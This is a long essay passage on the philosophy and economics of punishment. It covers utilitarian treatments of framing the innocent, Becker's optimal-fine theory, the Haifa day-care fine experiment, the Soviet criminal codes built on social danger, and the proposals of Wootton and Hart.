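One remedy would be to forbid legislators from punishing anyone who doesn't deserve it. Byas agrees that this might solve the problem. But legislators would then need to know what people deserve before any law exists, and many philosophers adopted a theory like Rawls's because they doubted that anyone could know this.

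### Doubting the example and accepting the conclusion

Some utilitarians reject Rawls's defence of their view. Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, agrees with McCloskey that it is absurd to answer these examples by applying the principle of utility to rules instead of acts. McCloskey (1965), in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, had argued that utilitarians who do so still end up endorsing unjust punishments. As Smart explains the point, an unjust system of punishment might be more useful than a just one.

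Sprigge objects instead that McCloskey's examples are often fanciful and so lose much of their force. He adds that utilitarians could not criticise ordinary morality if their advice never conflicted with it. The complaint about fanciful examples is fair when applied to the sheriff case. People learned to distrust officials who frame suspects in a world where such officials panic, lie and get caught, and it is hard for them to set that distrust aside when a philosopher stipulates that this sheriff won't. They may still suspect that there would have been no riot. But the complaint doesn't apply to Smilansky's argument, since real legislatures and courts do have to decide how much evidence is enough.

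Smart accepts that a consistent utilitarian must tell the sheriff to frame the man. McCloskey had written that Smart alone among contemporary utilitarians was "happy" to adopt this solution. Smart replied that he was not happy about it and hoped the case would always remain only a logical possibility. He also pointed out that refusing to commit the injustice is hard to accept, since it means letting hundreds of people die painfully.

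Earlier in his career, Smart was inclined to dismiss such conflicts with the phrase "so much the worse for the common moral consciousness". But by 1973, McCloskey's example had given him some sympathy for the opposite method, testing general principles against people's reactions to particular cases. He suspected that no ethical theory could satisfy all of a person's moral attitudes.

Smart's discussion of the sheriff's character is more helpful to the innocent man. A person who could bring himself to do the hanging would be dangerous, because he also has selfish motives and would be just as tough when they tempted him to do something terrible. A utilitarian might therefore prefer that he and the people around him be too squeamish to do it.

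### Better and worse without right and wrong

Smart still speaks of what the sheriff ought to do. In *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* (2006), the American philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that utilitarians should drop such talk from the foundations of their theory. Suppose morality requires a rich man to give 10% of his income to charity. Persuading someone who gives 9% to give 10% should then be more important than persuading someone who gives 11% to give 12%. But if the two people have the same income, the hungry receive the same extra amount in both cases, so a utilitarian has no reason to treat the cases differently. Norcross concludes that any line between right and wrong acts would be arbitrary, including one drawn just below the best possible act.

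Norcross therefore proposes scalar utilitarianism, which ranks the available acts from better to worse and measures how much better each is than the others. At the basic level, no act is required, permitted or forbidden. If a doctor could risk his life to fight an epidemic in a distant village, going is the best thing he can do, but Norcross doesn't say the doctor has a duty to go.

Suppose the sheriff could also move the threatened families out of town overnight, which would lead to 0.5 deaths on average. Moving them is best, framing the man is second (3.0) and doing nothing is worst (5.4). A scalar utilitarian never has to say that the sheriff must hang an innocent man, which is the conclusion that made Smart unhappy. But the scalar utilitarian also can't say that the sheriff must not do it, and still ranks framing above doing nothing. Guilt and innocence affect the ranking only through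 their consequences. Hanging an innocent man will usually be much worse than hanging a murderer because, for example, the murderer might kill again and the public might learn that the innocent man was framed.

Norcross still allows people to call acts "right" and "wrong" in conversation. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (Norcross, 2025), he suggests that an act is right if it is at least as good as the appropriate alternative, and that context determines which alternative is appropriate. The townspeople can therefore truly say that the sheriff acted wrongly in framing the man if they are comparing it with the overnight move, and rightly if they are comparing it with doing nothing. In both conversations they are judging how good his act was for the town as a whole, and the man he hanged counts as one death in the total.

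Kagan, in *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, complains that Norcross rejects rightness altogether in some passages and recommends this account of it in others. Mason, in *Degrees and Demands*, argues that morality does make demands, though sometimes in degrees. Norcross replies to Mason that blame and responsibility are important but derivative. He can't use them to define an act as wrong if people ought to blame or punish the agent, because he thinks that definition is circular, as Mill's would be if its "ought" were moral.

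A derivative idea of wrongness might still be very useful. In *Morality by degrees* (2020), Norcross allows that ideas of right and wrong may have practical benefits, since many people find it easier to follow simple commands than to weigh reasons of different strengths. "Never frame anyone" is a simple command, and a utilitarian would have to decide how strictly officials should follow it.

### How firmly to hold the rule

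If an official treats the command as a rule of thumb and sets it aside when a case looks exceptional, he will also set it aside in cases he has misjudged, because those look exceptional too. With the original numbers, framing someone whenever he feels certain saves 2.4 lives each time he is right and loses 3.0 each time he is wrong, and he feels equally certain in both cases. Unless he is right in more than five cases out of nine, the town is better off with an official who never considers framing anyone.

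The British philosopher R.M. Hare recommended that officials think and act as though punishing the innocent were wrong in itself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the argument, officials will do best this way because punishing the innocent would hardly ever be for the best, and they could not be trusted to recognise the rare exceptions.

An agent that cares only about welfare could follow this advice by choosing and training officials who would refuse without calculating the effects on welfare, be horrified by the suggestion, and condemn any colleague who took it up. These officials would have a concept of wrongdoing, even though someone gave it to them because it was useful, and in practice they might protect innocent people as reliably as Kant would. They needn't lose the concept when they learn where it came from, but an official who knows he would feel just as certain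 if he were mistaken has a reason to distrust his certainty.

Critics reply that the protection still depends on its effects, and on these numbers they are right. If better intelligence made the officials right nine times out of ten, each framing would prevent 4.86 deaths and do harm equivalent to 3.0 deaths. The agent would then have a reason to train its officials differently, even though the prisoners would be as innocent as before.

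The man in the cell can object that none of his choices put him there and none could have kept him out. Scanlon and Hieronymi would both take this complaint seriously. It depends on the idea that officials owe him something, so that hanging him would wrong him, but not on desert or on whether he has led a good life. The agent that trained the officials has no such idea. It spares him because officials who hang innocent men for the public good are usually mistaken about the public good, or get caught. A sheriff who cared only about welfare would hang the man if he knew that he wasn't mistaken and wouldn't be caught.

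## The calculated fine: whether the offender's gain should count

Economists have worked out how an official who cares only about welfare should set penalties such as fines for speeding or pollution. The modern theory comes from the American economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treats crime like factory smoke, as an activity that benefits one person and harms others. In his view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in what they stand to gain and lose.

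### How to calculate the fine

Suppose a woman can gain an amount g by doing something that harms someone else by h. If she does it, the police will catch her with probability p. If they catch her, she will pay a fine f, so her expected fine is pf. If she cares only about her own gains and losses and doesn't mind risk, she will offend when g is greater than pf.

Polinsky and Shavell (2005) explain in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* how the official should choose f. Each offence adds g to total welfare and subtracts h. Paying the fine doesn't change the total, because the public receives what the offender pays. Raising the fine slightly deters only people whose gain was barely more than the expected fine. If the expected fine was lower than the harm, their offences did more harm than good, so deterring them increases welfare. If it was higher, deterring them is a loss, because their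 offences did more good than harm. The official should therefore set the expected fine, pf, equal to the harm, h, which makes the best fine f = h/p.

For example, suppose the harm is $1,000 and the police catch one offender in four. The best fine is then $1,000/0.25, or $4,000. A legislature that looked only at the harm might have chosen $1,000.

| Gain from the offence | Fine of $1,000 (expected fine $250) | Fine of $4,000 (expected fine $1,000) | Effect of the offence on welfare |
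|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Doesn't offend | Doesn't offend | −$800 |
| $600 | Offends | Doesn't offend | −$400 |
| $1,500 | Offends | Offends | +$500 |

The higher fine stops the person who would gain $600 but not the one who would gain $1,500. The official doesn't want to stop the second person, because her offence raises welfare by $500.

This is easy to accept in some cases. Polinsky and Shavell mention someone who takes food from a cabin in the wilderness. If he is lost and starving, he gains far more than the owner loses, and hardly anyone would want a fine so high that he went hungry.

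The calculation doesn't depend on whether the act is wrong, and Becker welcomed this. Critics had complained that fines allow people to buy offences as they buy bread. He answered that any punishment can be seen as a price, so the price of stealing a car might be six months in jail. He compared a rich man's purchase of a car to a theft followed by a fine equal to the car's price. A poor man who steals a car goes to prison, in effect, because he can't pay that fine. Becker thought that if courts adopted optimal fines, their main task would be to measure harm, and much of criminal law would become a branch of tort law, under which people sue for compensation.

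### Prison, fault and very large fines

A fine can't take more than the offender has. If she owns only $2,000 and has a one-in-four chance of being fined, her expected fine is at most $500, so she will commit some offences that do more harm than good. The official may then have to threaten prison. A fine transfers money to someone else, but prison makes the offender suffer and the public pay for guards.

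Polinsky and Shavell show that an official in this position should punish only people who are at fault, which they define as having gained less than some threshold from the offense. If the official sets the threshold equal to the harm and makes the sentence severe enough, people who would gain less obey the law and the court acquits those who gain more, so in theory nobody goes to prison.

So an agent with no concept of wrongdoing can have a use for fault, but fault here means only that the offender gained less than the victim lost. A burglar could defend himself by proving how badly he wanted the ring, and the court would have to weigh that against the owner's loss.

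The same theory implies, alarmingly, that fines should be severe and rarely imposed. If people don't mind risk, fining one offender in a hundred $100,000 deters people as well as fining one in four $4,000, and it requires fewer police. The cheapest policy is then to take everything an offender owns and hardly ever catch anyone. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons for not going that far. The simplest is that most people do mind risk, so a small chance of ruin is a burden on those who offend.

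### Stigler's objection

The economist George Stigler thought that Becker had counted offenders' gains partly to avoid recommending ever harsher punishments. If some offences are worth committing, punishment can deter too much. But in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) asked what evidence there was that society places any value on what a murderer, rapist or arsonist gets out of the crime. He preferred to limit punishments on the grounds that the law must keep heavier penalties for worse crimes, since a thief who will lose his hand for taking five dollars might as well take $5,000.

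If the official leaves out the offender's gain, the offence with the $1,500 gain counts as a loss of $1,000, and the official will want to prevent it. That takes an expected fine of $1,500, which means an actual fine of $6,000, and deterring people with larger gains will take even larger fines. As a compromise, the official could count half of the gain. An offence would then be worth allowing only if the gain was more than $2,000, and the best fine would be $8,000.

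Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge in a footnote that excluding gains would call for more, and possibly complete, deterrence. Miceli (2021), in *Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?*, reports that most economists regard the difference as merely quantitative. Excluding the gain does only make the fine bigger, but an official who leaves out the $1,500 has ignored something that makes a person better off, and an agent that cares only about welfare needs a reason to do that.

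### Whether leaving out the gain assumes that the act is wrong

According to Miceli, the economists Lewin and Trumbull argued in 1990 that criminal law has a moral foundation and doesn't merely put a price on harm. In their view, calling conduct criminal means judging that it has no social value. They also thought that the stigma of a conviction teaches people which acts are forbidden.

But legislators have to decide what to make criminal in the first place. If an act's benefits stopped counting once the act was criminal, every ban would help to justify itself, as with the ban on whistling. Miceli uses civil disobedience to make a similar point. A black customer who sat down at a segregated lunch counter in the American South broke the law in some states, and a rule that ignored offenders' gains would have ignored hers. To exclude the arsonist's gain but count hers, the official needs a standard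 of right and wrong that doesn't come from the law.

The economist David Friedman objected to sorting people in this way. He argued that if economists start by dividing people into the deserving and the undeserving, they can't then claim that economics has shown why the law should stop the undeserving, because they have already assumed that conclusion.

Lewin and Trumbull could answer that counting the gain is also an ethical judgment. They would be right, since no fact of economics shows that a rapist's pleasure should count. But an agent that cares only about welfare has already made that judgment.

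Shavell suggested a narrower exclusion in 1985. He noted that society seems to give little value to an offender's enjoyment of the victim's suffering, but more to a gain such as reaching a destination on time. This distinction separates the sadist from the speeding driver without depending on what the law forbids. It resembles Hieronymi's claim that a student's pleasure in belittling his classmates doesn't count. But the sadist does enjoy himself, so to leave out his enjoyment, the agent must either deny that it makes him better off or admit that something besides welfare matters.

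An agent that cares only about welfare can sometimes have reason to disregard an offender's gain. Econlib, an online library of economics, explains that people turn to theft until the next potential thief would do about as well washing dishes. That thief's time and effort use up about as much value as he steals, so he has no equal gain to set against the victim's loss. Someone who wants a car can also usually buy one. If he values it more than the owner does, he can make an offer, so theft gets him little more than a purchase would, except that he avoids paying the price. Miceli cites work by Curry and Doyle showing that when offenders have a legal way to get the same benefit, maximising welfare amounts to minimising the costs of crime.

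These arguments work best for theft. A man who wants to hurt his former wife can't get the same satisfaction from a lawful purchase, and hurting her may take little effort. So the welfare reasons for ignoring the offender's gain are weakest for the violent crimes that made Stigler's objection persuasive.

### Kaplow and Shavell on fairness

In *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School argued that legislators should judge policies only by their effect on people's well-being and give no independent weight to fairness, including the idea that punishment should fit the crime. Their main argument is that following a principle of fairness can make everybody worse off.

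Using the earlier figures, suppose that once a year each resident of a town can gain $600 by harming another by $1,000, and that each would also be a victim once a year if everyone offended. The legislature sets the fine at $1,000, which it thinks is proportionate to the harm. But the police catch only one offender in four, so the expected fine is $250 and everyone offends. Each person gains $600, loses $1,000 and gets the fines back through lower taxes. A fine of $4,000 would raise the expected fine to $1,000, so nobody would offend and each person would be $400 better off.

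A retributivist can reply that in real towns the offenders and the victims are mostly different people. Proportion protects an offender from being fined for the three others who got away. She would accept the larger fine if everyone were equally likely to offend, but that doesn't show she has no complaint when they aren't. Kaplow and Shavell could answer that a principle that hurts everyone in the simple case needs a better defence before anyone relies on it in a complicated one. Calculation can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the calculation should include.

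Kaplow and Shavell's principle implies that illicit gains count, even pleasure in cruelty. They can still explain why people are reluctant to count such pleasures. People who enjoy hurting others tend to hurt them, so a society does well to discourage the taste. On this view, the habit of excluding such gains is useful, even though the gains do count.

Kaplow and Shavell also accepted that many people care about fairness and that this affects their well-being. Polinsky and Shavell show how to include such feelings. Suppose any fine above $100 for double parking would upset the public. To create an expected fine of $10, the police must catch one driver in ten if the fine is $100, but only one in a thousand if it is $10,000. Avoiding the public's discomfort may justify paying for the extra patrols.

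That protects the driver from ruin, but only because other people dislike seeing him ruined. If the public enjoyed it, their enjoyment would count in favour of the larger fine. The vigilantes who wanted blasphemers fined had this kind of preference.

### Guilt as a second penalty

Both fines and morality help keep people honest. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people feel guilty when they break a moral rule and virtuous when they keep it, and that other people's praise and disapproval add to the effect. Guilt doesn't depend on being caught, because someone who pushes into a cinema queue knows he has done it. It works well for queues, where there is little to gain by pushing in, but often fails with robbers and tax cheats, who have much more to gain.

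In a later paper, *Moral Rules, the Moral Sentiments, and Behavior* (2007), Kaplow and Shavell asked how a society that could instil feelings of guilt and virtue would use them to maximise welfare. They concluded that guilt is best used where it will deter most of the harmful acts, because guilt is unpleasant and few people will then feel it. Where only a few people can be persuaded to behave well, it is better to make those few feel virtuous.

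We can add guilt to the earlier formula. If offending makes a person feel as bad as losing m dollars would, she will offend only when g is greater than pf + m. The woman who owns $2,000 faces an expected fine of at most $500. If she would also feel $500 worth of guilt, she will refrain from every offence that does more harm than good, and the state won't need to threaten her with prison.

But guilt is a real loss, like prison and unlike a fine. Suppose someone could gain $1,500 by an offence that does $1,000 of harm, and that she would feel $600 worth of guilt. With the fine still at $4,000, the offence would cost her $1,600 on average, so she doesn't commit it, and society loses the $500 net gain that the offence would have produced without the guilt. If the official lowered the fine to $1,600, her expected cost, including guilt, would fall to $1,000. She would then offend, but her guilt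 would turn the $500 net gain into a $100 loss. A welfare-only agent would therefore prefer people to feel no guilt about acts that an ordinary fine can control.

This calculation assumes that changing the fine leaves the guilt alone. A field experiment in Israel gave economists a reason to doubt that.

### The day-care centres in Haifa

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in one part of Haifa from January to June 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the children, and the contract specified no penalty.

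The study lasted 20 weeks. For the first four, research assistants only recorded how many parents came late. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels, or about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The centres added the fine to the monthly bill, which was normally 1,400 shekels per child. The other four centres introduced no fine. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the assistants kept counting for four more weeks.

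The averages below show late pick-ups per centre per week.

| | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups rose for the first few weeks of the fine and then settled at about twice their original level. They did not fall when the fine ended, and the further rise was too small to be statistically significant.

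Late parents were certain to be caught, so p in the formula was 1. If nothing else had changed, a fine of 10 shekels should have reduced lateness slightly. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations of what else changed.

One explanation is that the fine gave parents information. Before it, they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often. The manager might even have refused to keep the child. When she responded with a fine of 10 shekels, they concluded that she was lenient and that nothing worse would follow. Cancelling the fine didn't make her seem any stricter. On this explanation, the parents could have been entirely selfish from the beginning.

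The other explanation is that the fine changed what being late meant. Parents had thought the teacher who waited was being generous and that they shouldn't abuse her patience. Once there was a charge, they thought of her time as something they could buy, and they no longer felt guilty. In the formula, f rose by 10 shekels but m fell by more. This explains the rise in lateness well. It doesn't explain as well why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, so Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They admit that they can't tell from their data which of the two explanations is right.

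A welfare-only agent may have no reason to be disappointed by the result. Babysitters in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late. If a babysitter's wage is a fair measure of the teacher's time, half an hour of it was worth between 7.50 and 10 shekels, so the 10-shekel fine was close to Becker's ideal. A parent who would happily pay 10 shekels for an extra half hour perhaps ought to take it. However, the owner kept the money instead of giving it to the teachers who waited. After the sixteenth week, when the fine ended, parents used the teachers' time without paying for it.

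### Later tests

The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the result. In a passage from *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'* (2005) that Econlib quotes, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records for accuracy and that he had not been allowed to talk to the teachers.

Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment, and this time the managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) covers ten centres over 18 weeks, six of them with a 10-shekel fine. As in the first study, late pick-ups rose at the centres with the fine, and they rose further after it ended. The new records also tracked individual families, and those that were late most often at the start increased their lateness the most. This answers part of Rubinstein's criticism, although the same two researchers ran both studies.

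Other researchers' results are mixed. Online respondents who read a description of the day-care case said that a fine would make them late less often, and that they would return to their old habits when it ended. They showed little sign that the fine had weakened their sense of obligation. But people may not act as they say they would, and parents may not foresee how a fine will change their feelings.

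Drivers respond to fines much as Becker would predict. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection in a Series of Experiments*, found that people ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. Drivers with convictions for violence or property crimes ran more red lights than others, but a higher fine reduced their violations by the same proportion as other drivers'. These drivers already faced a fine, though, and everyone knew that running a red light was an offence, whereas the Haifa parents were facing a fine for the first time.

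*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) contains the most informative test of the price explanation. People received money for agreeing to do a task. If they failed to do it, they kept the money but left their partner with extra work. One group paid nothing for failing, another paid the partner a small amount, and a third paid the partner in proportion to the extra work. On average, the three groups did the task equally often.

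That average combined two opposite effects. When there was a charge, people who generally cared about others did the task less often, and people who generally cared about themselves did it more often. In a fourth group, the payment went to the experimenter, so nobody could regard it as compensation for the partner. The people who cared about others now did the task more often. They seem to have been willing to leave their partner with extra work if they could pay for it, but not if the payment was only a penalty.

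Two other experiments make it harder to generalize from this. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2024) compared fines with damages of the same size and found that people took less care to avoid accidents under fines when the revenue went to a good cause. Perhaps a fine feels less like a penalty when it resembles a donation. *Fee vs Fine* let people take money, and charged some a fee beforehand and others an equal fine afterwards. The fee reduced the amount taken but the fine had no significant overall effect, so calling a charge a fine is evidently not enough to make people respect the rule behind it.

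### Prices, sanctions and condemnation

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the American legal economist Robert Cooter argued that putting a price on an activity works best when officials can measure the harm it does but don't know how much of the activity is best. They should instead forbid the activity and impose a sanction when they know how people ought to behave but can't measure the harm well. A price should equal the harm, whereas a sanction should be large enough to make nearly everyone comply, and it can rise for people who break the rule deliberately or repeatedly.

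The Haifa managers knew what time they wanted parents to come, which in Cooter's terms called for a sanction, but they charged something closer to a price. Gneezy and Rustichini remark that day-care centres in the United States often announce a much larger charge that grows with the delay, and parents there seem to be late less often.

Cooter's distinction requires a rule but not a moral wrong. A coordination-rule agent can insist that closing time is four o'clock and that nobody may buy the right to ignore it. Migotti (2015), in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, also denies that penalties are a kind of price, and he rejects the weaker claim that, because both attach costs to actions, the two are equivalent in practice.

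Feinberg's theory adds condemnation. In "The Expressive Function of Punishment" (1965), he argued that punishment expresses a community's resentment and disapproval, which lets it do things that a mere charge can't. If a pilot shoots down another country's aircraft without orders, his government can disavow the act by punishing him. When Texas law let husbands kill their wives' lovers with impunity, the state seemed to accept the killings. Punishing the husbands would have shown that it didn't, but setting a price for killing would not have, however high the price.

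Duff objects that people can express disapproval without caring whether anyone listens. On his communicative theory, punishment addresses the offender as someone who can understand why the act was wrong, answer the charge and come to repent. A bare threat gives people only a prudent reason to obey. Hegel compared such threats to raising a stick at a dog, and Duff shares his objection.

The notice at the Haifa centres would have failed Duff's test. It told parents that some of them had been coming late and that this would now cost 10 shekels, but it didn't mention the teachers who had to wait. Nobody has tried the same fine with a notice that mentioned the teachers, so it is unclear whether parents would have responded better to it.

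### Whether a welfare-only agent could mean it

A welfare-only agent that accepted the price explanation would have a good reason to condemn people. If a fine without disapproval makes parents feel entitled to be late, and a stern letter would get them to arrive on time, the agent will write the letter. It will choose the words for their effect and weigh the parents' discomfort against the teachers' lost time.

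A speaker can choose words for their effect and still be sincere, as long as he believes them. A friend does this when he waits for the right moment to tell someone an unwelcome truth. Suppose an arsonist got $600 worth of pleasure from a fire that did $1,000 of damage. A welfare-only agent can sincerely tell him that he left people worse off and cared too little about it. This might even move the arsonist, and Duff would presumably count that as part of what punishment should achieve.

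The agent would have to say something different to an arsonist who enjoyed the same fire more. If his pleasure was worth $1,500, and the fire frightened nobody and encouraged no imitators, the agent believes he did some good. It may condemn him anyway, because a rule against arson works better without exceptions, but it would be deceiving him. It would also have no honest answer if the building's owner complained that his enjoyment was no excuse for burning it down.

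## The Soviet code of 1926 and Wootton's proposal: criminal law without guilt

Becker's official waits until someone does harm and then charges for it. An official who wanted to prevent harm could instead look for people who are likely to cause it. The Italian lawyer and politician Enrico Ferri (1856–1929) built a theory of criminal law on this idea, and Soviet lawyers borrowed its vocabulary for their first criminal codes. Wootton (1963), a magistrate and social scientist, made a much milder proposal for Britain in *Crime and the Criminal Law*. She would have kept trials and offences, but courts would have considered an offender's state of mind only after convicting him.

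### Ferri's draft code

Ferri thought free will was an illusion. In his view, crimes had causes in a person's body, mind and surroundings, as diseases do, so it made no sense for a court to measure moral guilt. He held that people were answerable for their acts simply because they lived in society, and that society could defend itself against them whether or not they were to blame. He thought courts should instead assess how dangerous the offender was.

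In 1919, the Italian minister of justice asked Ferri to lead a commission on reforming the penal code. The commission's draft, described in Lacchè's *Criminal Justice in Italy*, made social defence the only aim of criminal justice. Its 131 articles sorted offenders into types, told judges which circumstances made a person more or less dangerous, and set a minimum term but no maximum for some sanctions. Under a code of this kind, two men who stole identical bicycles could be treated very differently. A first-time thief who was ashamed might soon go home, while a man who had lived by theft for years could be held until officials thought he was safe.

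Ferri kept two traditional safeguards. The state could apply a criminal sanction only to someone who had committed an offence that the law already defined, and only a judge could impose it. But the requirement of an offence is hard to derive from Ferri's theory. If an offence matters only as a symptom of danger, then other symptoms, such as bad company or an unproved accusation, might justify a sanction just as well. Eugenio Florian, who belonged to the same school, complained that Ferri relied so heavily on the offence that dangerousness became "nothing but a name".

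The Harvard criminologist Sheldon Glueck had a more practical objection. Lacchè reports that Glueck doubted legislators could list in advance what makes a person dangerous. He wanted courts to decide guilt and leave the choice of treatment to a specially qualified board, which could revise it as the offender changed.

Italy never enacted Ferri's draft. According to *Fascism as Social Defence*, Mussolini's government abandoned it and gave traditional penalties even more emphasis than before.

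### What the Soviet codes said

Soviet courts had no criminal code from the revolution of 1917 until 1922. Judges relied on scattered decrees and on what the government called their revolutionary or socialist legal consciousness. A 1919 trial in Moscow shows how easily a court could treat guilt and danger as the same thing. The defendant, Oscar Wipper, had helped prosecute Mendel Beilis, a Jew falsely charged with ritual murder, in 1913. After the revolution, Wipper worked for a supply committee in Kaluga.

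The Soviet prosecutor, Nikolai Krylenko, accused Wipper of helping to rig the Beilis trial and of stirring up hatred. He also asked the court to imagine Wipper working as a prosecutor again in Kharkov, which an anti-Bolshevik army had captured that summer. Krylenko admitted that Wipper had served the new state well but still demanded his death. The court sentenced Wipper to prison until the final establishment of communism.

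The first Soviet criminal code came into force in Russia, the largest Soviet republic, in 1922. Its aim was to protect the workers' state "from crimes and from socially dangerous elements" (translated in Seventeen Moments, *First Soviet Criminal Code*, 1922). Russia replaced it in 1926 with a new code, which the other republics largely copied. Gsovski (1955), in *Government, Law and Courts Behind the Iron Curtain*, traces the codes' terminology to Ferri. Gsovski wrote as a critic during the Cold War, but he quotes the provisions at length, and more recent legal histories agree with him about the main ones.

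| | Code of 1922 | Code of 1926 |
|---|---|---|
| What courts imposed | Punishments and other measures of social defence | Measures of social defence only |
| People with criminal connections | Exile for up to three years | Measures of social defence if their connections or past activities made them dangerous |
| Dangerous acts that the code didn't list | Courts applied the article on the most similar crime | The same |
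| State of mind | Punishment required intention or negligence | Measures that replaced punishment required intention or negligence |

Officials interpreted the rule on exile broadly. In 1923, the justice commissariat told courts that they could treat a person as dangerous even when the prosecution had failed to prove its charge. For example, judges who lacked the evidence to convict a man of stealing a horse could still exile him if they were convinced that he associated with horse thieves.

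The rule on similar crimes, known as analogy, removed another protection, the principle in most European codes that nothing is a crime unless a law already forbids it. Soviet judges could start from the danger of an act and then look for an article that roughly fitted. The rule lasted for more than thirty years, although many Soviet lawyers defended it as a temporary way to fill gaps in a new code and the commissariat told courts to use it only in exceptional cases.

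The code's focus on danger could also help a defendant. Under section 8 of the 1926 code, a court was to impose nothing on someone who had committed a crime but was no longer dangerous. Kant's last murderer might have gone free under this rule, and so might the rapist Chaney in Moore's version of the case, after his accident and inheritance.

The code never fully replaced guilt with danger. Section 10 allowed "judicially correctional" measures, which included prison, fines and shooting, only against people who had acted intentionally or negligently. Gsovski quotes a Soviet lawyer, Staroselsky, who wrote in 1927 that the reformers had abolished guilt but still recognised criminal intent and negligence, which made no sense without guilt.

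### How much the theory explains

The secret police applied the idea of danger more consistently than the courts did. In 1934, the government allowed a special board of the interior commissariat to exile people it considered socially dangerous, or send them to labour camps for up to five years, without finding that they had committed any offence. In 1946, the Soviet Supreme Court ruled that ordinary courts could not penalise anyone they had not found guilty of a crime.

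The language of crime and punishment had meanwhile returned. It appeared in a 1934 law on treason, and by 1937 the authorities were condemning the earlier vocabulary as a subversive distortion of Marxism. In 1935 Krylenko had published a draft code based on dangerousness that listed no specific crimes. The government never adopted the draft, and had Krylenko executed in 1938.

The timing is evidence against blaming the theory for the terror, since the worst years of Stalin's repression came just as Soviet lawyers were bringing guilt back. A law of 1935 let criminal courts impose adult penalties, including death, on children as young as twelve. Gsovski also describes a woman who sold her shoes and two metres of silk because her child was ill. A court sentenced her to seven years for speculation, an ordinary offence in the code, and the Supreme Court acquitted her only after she had served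 part of the sentence.

The government also punished people without having to consider them guilty or dangerous. Under another law of 1934, if a soldier fled abroad, relatives who lived with him or depended on him faced five years' exile in Siberia, even if they had known nothing about his plans. The law used families as hostages to deter soldiers from fleeing.

The comparison with Italy supports the same conclusion, since Mussolini's dictatorship rejected Ferri's draft and found that traditional penalties served its purposes. In Russia, the terror began before the codes. Lenin had said that the courts must not do away with it, and the secret police could ignore the codes. Dictatorship therefore seems to explain most of the cruelty and nearly all of its scale.

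But the theory did make some of these practices easier to defend. Exiling the man whose horse theft nobody could prove is plainly unjust if a sanction is a response to guilt, but if it is a precaution, the failed prosecution is just one piece of evidence about how dangerous he is. Gsovski makes this point when he says that a truly protective measure should apply to any dangerous person, guilty or not.

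A welfare-only agent would not have written the Soviet codes. A Soviet textbook of 1948 defined crime as an act that endangered the interests of the ruling class. A welfare-only agent counts everyone's interests, including those of the people it exiles, and it would also count the fear such a law causes. But it has no reason in principle to wait for an offence before detaining someone. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people with criminal friends will assault someone this year. The agent would probably not detain all 100 for a year to prevent 10 assaults. If a better test picked out a group in which 90 of every 100 would commit an assault, the agent might well detain them all.

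In December 1958, five years after Stalin's death, the Soviet Union adopted new principles of criminal law, which ended the use of analogy. According to Lityński's *O Podstawach ustawodawstwa karnego ZSRR z 1958 r*, their declared purposes of punishment included repression, prevention and re-education.

### Wootton's two stages

For most serious crimes, a prosecutor in Britain has to prove mens rea, Latin for "a guilty mind". This usually means proving that the defendant intended the harm, knew about it or knowingly took an unjustified risk. Wootton thought the requirement made sense if courts existed to punish wickedness, but was illogical if they existed to prevent harm. A driver who kills a pedestrian does the same harm whether he was malicious, careless or incompetent, and courts have the same reason to prevent more deaths.

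Wootton therefore proposed that courts consider a defendant's state of mind only after establishing what the defendant did. Suppose a woman walks out of a shop in a coat she hasn't paid for. A court trying her for theft must acquit her if she forgot she was wearing it. Under Wootton's scheme, the court would first establish only that she took the coat. It would then ask why, which would help it decide how to stop her from doing it again. It might send her home if she was absent-minded, arrange treatment if she was ill, or lock her up if she stole for a living.

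This would also spare courts from having to decide whether a man who gave in to an impulse was unable to resist it or just didn't. Wootton thought nobody could answer that question, including psychiatrists. She expected that once courts stopped asking it, the difference between prisons and hospitals would fade, and both would become "places of safety" where offenders received whatever treatment worked best.

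Wootton's scheme lacks the worst features of the Soviet codes. An independent court must still find that the defendant did something that a published law forbids, so nobody can be imprisoned just for their associations. Because a conviction would no longer imply wickedness, the woman with the coat would have less reason to resent it. But the aim of prevention does not by itself limit what the court may do after a conviction. If a harmless-looking theft revealed a condition that takes ten years to treat, the court could order ten years of treatment.

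### Hart's choosing system

Hart agreed with Wootton that the purpose of punishment is to reduce crime. He defended mens rea for the protection it gives people, not as a measure of wickedness, and argued that they have reason to want this protection even if they reject retribution entirely.

In "Legal Responsibility and the Excuses" (1958), Hart compared criminal excuses with the conditions that make a will or a contract invalid. If a man signs a contract because someone has tricked him or is pointing a gun at him, the law won't hold him to it. People can therefore use contracts to carry out their plans without much fear of obligations they never chose. Excuses such as accident, mistake and insanity give people similar protection from criminal punishment. Hart called a criminal law with such excuses a choosing system, because it sets a known penalty for breaking each rule and lets people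 decide whether to obey.

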